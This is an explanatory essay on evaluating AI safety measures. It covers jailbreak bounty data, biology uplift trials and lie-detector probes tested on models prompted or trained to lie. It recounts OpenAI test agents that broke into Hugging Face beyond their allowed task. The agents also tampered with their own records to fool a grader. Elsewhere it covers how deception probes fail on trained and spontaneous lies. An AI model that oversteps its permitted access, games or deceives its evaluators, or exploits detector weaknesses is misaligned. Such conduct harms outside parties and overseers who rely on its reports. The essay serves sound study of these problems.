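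Bounty reports can still improve other tests. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes experiments with 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, British and American government institutes, and academic papers. Nineteen disguised the messages with ciphers. In the challenge covered by *Guarding the Guardrails*, however, impersonation and fiction were the most common approach, and encoding had the lowest success rate. The difference may come from how the researchers chose the 28 jailbreaks. They needed methods that a computer could apply to any request with a fixed template, which suits a cipher better than a long conversation under a false identity. Because they pooled the three sources, their collection can't show whether bounty hunters attack differently from government experts.

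Some bounty hunters may also be genuine attackers. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it. This person claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. They also seem to have searched other people's bounty reports for information about their targets. The claim comes from a criminal and may be false. If it is true, the companies paid someone for reporting a weakness without knowing that the same person was attacking them, and a study that labelled every bounty hunter as harmless would have mislabelled this person.

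### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had told to attack practice targets broke into a real company. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone without internet access. They had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because OpenAI wanted to measure what they could do.

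In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an internal service meant for downloading software as a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, and those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

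Agents on the board soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they believed the program grading them would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their attempts to find solutions online. Under both explanations, the agents broke in to pass the test, and there is no sign that they meant to damage Hugging Face or make money from it. The break-in was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag.

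OpenAI's instructions allowed the agents to use only the intended flaw, and METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined it anyway, partly because they thought it would help the other agents.

METR's account also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found no case where GPT-5.6 Sol lied about them, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

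Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did, as the following dates show.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 8 July | Agents set up the message board that they later use for the attack |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's computers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
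| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face noticed the attack when a system that uses language models to sort security alerts linked several suspicious signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI already had a warning from May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its importance.

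The agents don't fit the usual definition of either a simulated or a genuine attacker. OpenAI had recruited them and told them to attack something, but it had not chosen Hugging Face as the target, and Hugging Face had not agreed to a test. The passwords they used and the data they copied were real. But they had no harmful aim apart from the test, because they broke in to improve their score on it.

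The distinction made little difference to Hugging Face's detectors. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were not. Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing detection rules target the same kinds of behaviour. The equal-signals assumption was therefore reasonable for a detector that monitors network activity. The defenders also had no warning, unlike the airport screeners who recognised the testers' bag.

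But one detected attack isn't enough to calculate a detection rate, and these agents may have been easier to notice than spies. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of their actions. The agents worked hard to disguise some of their activity, but in the cases METR saw, they tampered with their own records to fool the automated grader, not human investigators. A spy who cared more about staying hidden on Hugging Face's network might have moved more slowly and left fewer traces.

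The incident also shows how errors can enter a record of genuine attacks. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and thought the attacker might have used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Anyone listing genuine attacks that day would have had reason to include it, not knowing it had begun as a test.

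When Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The company had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. GTG-1002, by contrast, had got help from a commercial model by pretending to defend networks. Attack success rates leave out false alarms like Hugging Face's, so testers also need people with legitimate reasons to send material that looks like an attack.

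## Volunteers standing in for would-be weapon makers

A forbidden answer from an AI model may not make anyone more dangerous, because the person may lack the skill to follow it or could have found the same information in a library. To measure how much a model helps, researchers run uplift trials. Volunteers attempt a task that resembles a step towards making a weapon, some with an AI system and the rest with only the internet. The researchers treat the difference between the groups' results as the extra help a malicious person would get. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify how a study works, what it estimates or whether the effect is good or bad.

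Uplift trials measure how well the volunteers themselves perform, not how well a detector works. Researchers therefore have to assume that AI would help a real attacker as much as it helps a volunteer, instead of making the equal-signals assumption.

These trials substitute a volunteer for the attacker and a safe task for the dangerous one, and either substitution can fail on its own. Even with perfectly representative volunteers, the results would be misleading if the safe task needed different skills. Volunteers can carry out a harmless task or plan a harmful one on paper, but no ethical trial can let them carry out the harmful plan.

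### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had volunteers do real but harmless laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus that doesn't cause disease, and measuring a quantity of RNA. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

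The researchers recruited volunteers around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Participants could have no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main laboratory techniques. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol. The money gave them a reason to keep attending, but they didn't have the motive of someone who wants a weapon, and polygraph research suggests that motives can change results.

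The study had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told volunteers what to achieve but not how, and volunteers had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Neither group could ask other people for advice or study the tasks at home.

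Twelve volunteers in the internet group and 13 in the AI group left early or attended fewer than 35 sessions. Because these numbers are so similar, drop-out probably doesn't explain the result.

### Five successes without AI and four with it

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers had assumed a figure for this when they planned the trial, and a separate study collected forecasts of it from specialists and from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

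| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Almost everyone failed, with or without AI, so the trial had little power to detect a difference. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant advantage. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

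The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no uplift and a large uplift, and the estimated probability that AI helped at all was 86%. They turned to this analysis after low completion rates had weakened their planned one, so it deserves less weight than one they had specified in advance.

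Other results suggest the AI may have helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than the internet group completed the step. With another month, some participants might have finished the whole sequence, or all of them might have got stuck at the same difficult step.

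The trial does count against very large effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold uplift is well outside the interval for mid-2025 models.

### Wrong advice and clumsy hands

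Those models may have helped so little because people can't learn hands-on skills from text, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle, better models might not change the result much.

But the models also often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the volunteers' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was frequent, but that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The 2025 result may therefore understate what a novice could do now, though accurate advice doesn't guarantee that a novice can carry it out. Only a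 new laboratory trial could show whether novices can, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one with 2026 models.

### Harmful plans on paper

Earlier studies mostly had people write plans instead. In an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, experts played malicious planners and prepared a hypothetical biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported no significant difference in how workable the plans were. RAND summarised this as evidence that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

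The exercise was too small to detect a modest change reliably. It had 15 teams of three, according to Walsh (2024), who warned against treating its findings as conclusive. Even with the teams split as evenly as possible between the two conditions, a comparison of that size would usually miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

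The same is true of OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested GPT-4. The Decoder reported that the participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one biology course. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of their answers, too small to be conclusive. Including experts was a strength, because a model might help experts and beginners differently.

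When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a project with OpenAI later that year, it noted that the earlier experiments had covered only written tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) then described a pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The results tended to favour the AI group, but ten participants were too few to establish an effect. Hong and colleagues' trial was about 15 times as large and was still too small to establish one.

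Written tests still show much larger benefits than laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI did substantially better than novices with the internet on biology problems they could solve at a computer. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times. The gap suggests that people often reject a model's correct answers or fail to elicit its best ones, though the models working alone may have been newer than those the novices used.

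### Five hundred plans for Amazon

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest written trial so far, which tested a model that Amazon had not yet released. In it, 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For all but the nuclear plans, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The researchers excluded people with no training, whom they thought unable to act on a model's instructions, and experts, who could already plan an attack.

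Each participant received a page describing an attacker's life, radicalisation and motives, and wrote the plan in the first person as that attacker. The acting matters less here than it did for the FAST volunteers, because experts scored the plans on accuracy, completeness and chance of success, which don't depend on whether the writer felt any hatred. But the script fixed the weapon, the target and the budget, whereas a real attacker could pick whatever suited his skills or drop an idea that was too hard.

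Some participants planned using only the internet, and others using only the model. A third group planned with the internet on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans improved by this standard, and the model made the least difference to the biological plans.

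No group in the revision test revised its plans without the model. Anyone may improve a plan by spending four more hours on it, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the extra time. A group that came back on the second day with only the internet would have solved this.

Scoring paper plans is also difficult. For the biological plans written with the model's help, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while experts on terrorist operations put it at 19.6%. Neither panel could check its estimates against an outcome. Gupta and colleagues used records of real attackers to decide what counted as a high chance of success. In a database of 89 known plots to release a biological agent, 23 led to the use of an agent and none caused 100 or more casualties. These records are a sensible check on the experts' estimates, but they leave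 out plots that nobody discovered and can't show how the recorded attackers would have done with AI.

### Would an attacker gain more or less than a volunteer?

A trial measures the difference AI makes to people's chances of success, so an advantage that real attackers have over volunteers doesn't necessarily make the result too low. Someone who works on a problem for two years is more likely to solve it, with or without AI. The result is wrong for attackers only if AI adds more or less to their chances than to volunteers'.

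AI could help attackers more than it helps volunteers if attackers are unusually able. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the success rate of the most capable tenth of people from 10% to 30%, while the rest succeed 5% of the time with or without it. Among 1,000 people, 55 would succeed without AI and 75 with it. A trial of ordinary volunteers would find that AI multiplied successes by about 1.4, but if most people who attempted an attack came from the capable tenth, the figure for attackers would be closer to three. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more, such as people with better reasoning skills or more experience of AI, and found none. But they could check this only for the cell-growing task, and a study of this size could easily miss such a group.

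Attackers could also have more time to learn how to use a model well. Four hours of training did not make the volunteers skilled users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though some models can use pictures to help diagnose a failed experiment. But volunteers who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so practice alone might not have helped much.

Many would-be attackers are probably less capable than the volunteers, most of whom were studying science or engineering at university. They would also lack much of what the trial provided, which included a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and safety training. The volunteers never had to combine the separate tasks into one project, as an attacker would. Good advice about laboratory work is useless to someone who can't obtain the equipment or organise the project. But AI might help with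 both, and the trial could not measure that help because it gave volunteers the laboratory.

Fear of discovery could also make an attacker gain less or more from a model than a volunteer does. A volunteer can order materials and ask a model anything without worrying about the police. An attacker might avoid a commercial model because the company can read his messages, and would then gain nothing from it. If he used one anyway, he might gain more, because he could not safely ask a biologist for help and would rely on the model instead. The trial resembled this second case because it banned volunteers from asking other people for advice. An attacker with knowledgeable friends would gain less from the model.

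Substituting a safe task for a dangerous one creates similar uncertainty. The manual work seems comparable, since growing harmless cells takes much the same care as growing cells for a worse purpose. It is harder to generalise from the model's behaviour, because a model with its safeguards on might help with the harmless task and refuse the dangerous one. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their result applies more to someone who has got past the safeguards than to an ordinary customer.

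Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and well-equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more for them. Raising a skilled team's chance of success from 40% to 50% is an uplift of only 1.25 times, but it adds 100 successes per 1,000 attempts. Tripling a novice's chance from 0.1% to 0.3% adds two. The total effect also depends on how many people try, and there are far more novices than skilled teams.

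Luca Righetti, another of the laboratory trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, although experts are harder to recruit and their success at new research is harder to define. Using experts would reduce one source of error, but the participants would still be volunteers.

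### Using the results to decide on a release

OpenAI described its 2024 study as a possible "tripwire", meaning that a positive result would prompt further investigation. After its own trial found uplift in the radiological plans, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the weaknesses the trial had exposed and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer exceeded their thresholds. If the retest used the same scenario, the model may have learned to handle that scenario better than others, so testing it on new scenarios would be a stronger check.

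In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also strengthened their precautions without proof of uplift, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. This was a reasonable response to weak evidence, because a trial that finds no significant uplift may have been too small to detect it.

A company that released every model without statistically significant uplift would be using the trial as a detector with a poor detection rate. With a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, and equally low success rates, the company would clear a model that doubled the odds of success about 64% of the time. With a smaller and cheaper trial, it would clear such models even more often. A safer rule would be to set a limit on uplift beforehand and release the model only if the whole plausible range falls below it. Under this rule,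 the estimate of 1.4 times per task, with an interval extending to 2.62, would pass if the limit were five times and fail if it were two.

Good trials are also slow and expensive. Righetti writes that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new leading models came out during the trial. He suggests large trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. If a trial showed a problem with a model already in use, the company could tighten its safeguards. It could not do this for a model that people had downloaded, so the evidence on downloadable models has to come before release.

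## Lie detectors for AI models, tested on models told to lie

Some researchers worry that a future AI model could pursue aims its developers did not intend and lie to them about it. A reliable lie detector would help catch such a model, but nobody has a collection of models known to lie in this way to test a detector on. Researchers therefore tell or train a model to lie, then measure how well a detector distinguishes its lies from honest answers. The model is the simulated attacker, and the detector analyzes the model's text or internal activity.

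### A weighted sum of internal values

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight, and adds up the results and a constant:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The *h* values are activations, the *w* values are weights and *b* is the constant. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with weights of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.6. An answer with activations of 2, 1 and −1 would score 2.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5. An answer with activations of 0.5, 1.5 and 0 would score 0.6 − 1.2 + 0 − 0.6 = −1.2. With a threshold of 0.4, the probe would flag the first answer but not the second.

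A computer finds the weights that best separate examples labelled honest from examples labelled dishonest. Like the network in iBorderCtrl, the probe can pick up any difference between the two sets, even one unrelated to lying.

In early 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published what later papers call the Apollo probe. Its training data paired simple factual statements with an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive (Cooney, Africa and Irving, *Did you lie?*, 2026). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) quotes an honest instruction, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", followed by the start of a sentence about the blue whale. Because the same kind of statement follows both instructions, the probe can't just learn which statements are false, but it may learn to recognise the instruction to deceive instead of the deception.

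Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore also tested the probe in scenarios where nobody had told the model to lie. In one, the model plays a stock trader who receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie.

They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the method uses the average score of each answer. After they corrected this, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73%. The correction changed only the threshold, so the probe separated lies from honest answers as well as before.

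Probes can look almost perfect on prompted lies. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 on the accuracy index used for the polygraph when tested in four other languages.

### Different kinds of lie

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published a harder test, Liars' Bench, in late 2025. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers by four models, in seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. Kretschmar's team trained probes on models told to be honest or to deceive, and set the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. On most of the datasets, the probes did little better than guessing.

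In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four of the datasets, using answers from a Mistral model. They trained one probe on other examples, including 1,000 from DolusChat, a separate collection of truthful and deceptive answers. They trained another on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. This second probe read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its answer had been deceptive. The table gives the accuracy index, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The shallow layer is a fifth of the way through the model, and the deep layer is about two-thirds of the way through.

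| What the model lies about | Trained on other lies, shallow layer | Trained on other lies, deep layer | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous science question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

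The last column suggests that the model's activations differ between lies and honest answers, but that a probe needs examples of the right kind of lie to find the difference. Developers would not have such examples for a model whose lies they had never caught.

The scores of 0.14 and 0.13 are much worse than guessing because the probe usually gave the honest answer the higher score. Moustafa and colleagues think that a model's internal state when it denies having hazardous knowledge is the reverse of its state when it makes something up.

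A simpler possible explanation is the wording of the answers. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of one Llama model's 139 lies in this dataset were denials of knowledge. A rule that flagged every denial as a lie would have scored 0.916 without using any activations. A probe that tended to give denials lower scores than other answers would therefore score very badly, even if it detected nothing about lying.

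To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues tested detectors only on answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For the Llama model, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. Detectors built from role-play compare the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters with those when it plays honest ones. They did no better than randomly chosen weights could. Another detector, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, separated the lies from the honest answers on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

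The false alarm rate also depends on which honest answers the detector is tested on. A threshold that flags 1% of answers to everyday requests may flag a far larger share of the honest answers from a model under pressure to lie, just as innocent suspects may react more strongly than innocent volunteers. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

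### Why clear examples are scarce

Liars' Bench deliberately covers only lies, not deception more broadly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as trying to achieve an outcome by making someone believe something false.

The AI models that worry Smith and colleagues would lie because of what the lie will make someone believe, as a poker player does when bluffing. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably more like an opossum, which plays dead by instinct. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary the situation and check whether the model's behaviour depends on what the other person believes.

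Another difficulty is that a model may be role-playing when it appears to lie. In one test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. The president asks whether the documents are secure after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention and locking eyes with him. It seemed to be writing a scene, and a novelist whose character lies is not trying to deceive the reader. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

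A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying, and a lie detector would have been right not to flag the claim.

These difficulties suggest why instructed and strategic deception may differ inside a model. A model told to lie doesn't have to work out whom to mislead or whether lying would help. Its activations may also reflect the instruction itself, which a probe can learn to recognise. A model that deceived for its own aim would have no such instruction, and might need to keep track of that aim and of what the listener already knows. Both cases might still share an internal sign that the model is stating something it believes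 to be false, but that would need to be tested.

Researchers also disagree about whether any model deceives in the full sense. Smith and colleagues say a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps predict its behaviour. Some philosophers also require an internal state that represents the belief. Even on the looser view, the evidence is poor. We can often guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. But we know neither a chatbot's aims nor its beliefs, and its only actions are more statements, which may contradict each other.

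Agents offer better evidence because they act as well as talk. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tampered with their own records to fool an automated grader, although nobody had told them to. But they were trying to pass OpenAI's test, so even this is not a clear case of a model deceiving for an aim unrelated to its testers.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues tried to create examples of lying with better evidence of what the model believed. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to deny something may simply have learned the denial as a response.

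They then trained 13 models of their own from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. One type had learned to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. It used feminine verb forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this, then did so. In new situations where gender was relevant, the models trained to keep this kind of secret assumed the learned gender 60% of the time in the older Qwen version and 78% in the newer one.

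For comparison, Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to lie about trivia questions they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested the Apollo probe and a "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no to whether it lied. A third detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to each answer on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies, so guessing gives 0.5.

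| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Accuracy index, prompted lies | Accuracy index, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's classifications of the trained models' answers were almost worthless, although its scores still carried some information. Its threshold, set on ordinary conversations, was wrong for these models. Moving the threshold would help only partly, because the scores also separated lies from honest answers less well. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a drop in the index from 0.91 to 0.75 halves the gap between the average scores for lies and honest answers. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the detection rate would then fall from 73% to 37%.

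Training may not explain the whole drop, because the trained models also told different kinds of lie. To check this, Cooney and colleagues instructed one of the Qwen models to keep the gender secret, without training it to. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than guessing, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie even when a model is instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that training did weaken that probe.

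A fourth detector, another AI model that reads the reasoning as well as the answer, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which made the remaining lies easier for this detector to catch. Studies of malingering tests have much the same problem when they use one test to identify the fakers for evaluating another.

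These trained models may not resemble a model that learned to deceive without being told to. The researchers produced the training examples by telling a model to hide a behaviour, so their lies may still have much in common with prompted ones.

### Lies nobody asked for

Models sometimes deceive without being told to, so researchers can compare instructed and uninstructed deception more directly. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama models on scenarios that contained an embarrassing fact. In one, food deliveries to refugee shelters contained only 60% of the promised supplies, and the model has to report on them. The researchers included instructions to deceive in only some of the prompts.

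They then measured how often a probe scored the deceptive answer in a scenario higher than the truthful one. It did so 90% to 100% of the time for prompted deception and 53% to 72% of the time for unprompted deception, where the rate depended on the model and on whether the probe was trained on the model's own answers or on ready-made ones. At its working threshold, the probe flagged 9% of unprompted deceptive answers from the smaller model and 2% from the larger one.

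Mixing prompted and unprompted deceptive answers can hide this failure. Only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive answers in the test were unprompted. If a probe caught 99% of the prompted answers and 2% of the unprompted ones, its overall detection rate would still be 95%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do not treat the result as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because many of the unprompted deceptions were subtle. In one scenario, explosives disguised as religious artefacts had passed through a checkpoint undetected. The supposedly deceptive answer disclosed this in almost the same words as the truthful one. The probe gave both answers nearly the same score, and it is hard to say that it should have scored them differently.

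Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, got better results with an earlier Llama model, the same size as the larger one Hollinsworth and colleagues tested. The model told instructed lies when ordered to deceive, and spontaneous lies in scenarios that gave it a reason to deceive. The table shows the balanced accuracy of the best probes.

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
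|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Luikham also compared the directions in which the two kinds of deception shifted the activations. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.52 for made-up facts and 0.44 for omissions. The two kinds of deception therefore seem to overlap only partly inside this model. Just before the model began its answer, the directions were almost unrelated, and a probe trained on spontaneous deception could hardly detect it at that point (0.53).

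The near-chance results of Hollinsworth and colleagues may differ from the 0.89 partly because they matched each deceptive answer with a truthful one from the same scenario. Luikham sorted spontaneous answers by what the model chose to do, so the honest and deceptive answers may have come from different scenarios, and a probe could have scored higher by recognising the scenario. Luikham tested only one model. Another AI model labelled the spontaneous answers and agreed with a human on 82% to 85% of a sample.

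### Does failing a staged test rule a detector out?

Researchers can defend testing detectors on prompted and trained lies by arguing that these are the only lies for which the tester knows the truth, and that a detector that can't catch them is unlikely to catch lies by a model with its own goals.

The first claim is only partly right. The tester knows what the prompt or training told the model to do, but still has to infer what the model believed. Asking the model doesn't settle this, because models make false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama model 22 questions about hidden aims and training, and it falsely confessed in four of its answers.

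Luikham's results offer some support for the second claim. The probe that worked on spontaneous lies also worked on instructed ones. If this is generally true, a probe that fails on instructed lies will also fail on spontaneous ones. The gender-secret experiment is consistent with this, since the two detectors that failed on the prompted version also failed on the trained one. But Luikham's finding covers one type of detector on one model, and testers created both kinds of lie in the gender-secret experiment.

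A detector that works correctly could also fail a staged test. Smith and colleagues point out that a perfect detector of strategic deception might miss reflexive lies. A detector that responds to a model's plan to mislead someone might correctly ignore a model that is following an order or playing a part. Similarly, one scale in the interview for detecting faked illness worked better on suspected malingerers than on students told to fake.

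Whether a lie detector fails can also depend on which model is lying. The AI judge did little better than guessing on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B (0.53), but scored 0.95 and 0.97 on prompted lies by the two Qwen models that Cooney and colleagues used for training. The Qwen models write out their reasoning, so the judge had more evidence. It would therefore have been a mistake to reject the judge because of its result on Llama.

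Whether the second claim holds therefore depends on what the detector is meant to detect. A probe that is supposed to respond whenever a model knowingly says something false should work on instructed lies, as long as the model still believes the truth. If it fails on them, its designers have little reason to trust it elsewhere. The same failure is much weaker evidence against a detector of strategic deception, because a model told to lie may have had no strategy to detect.
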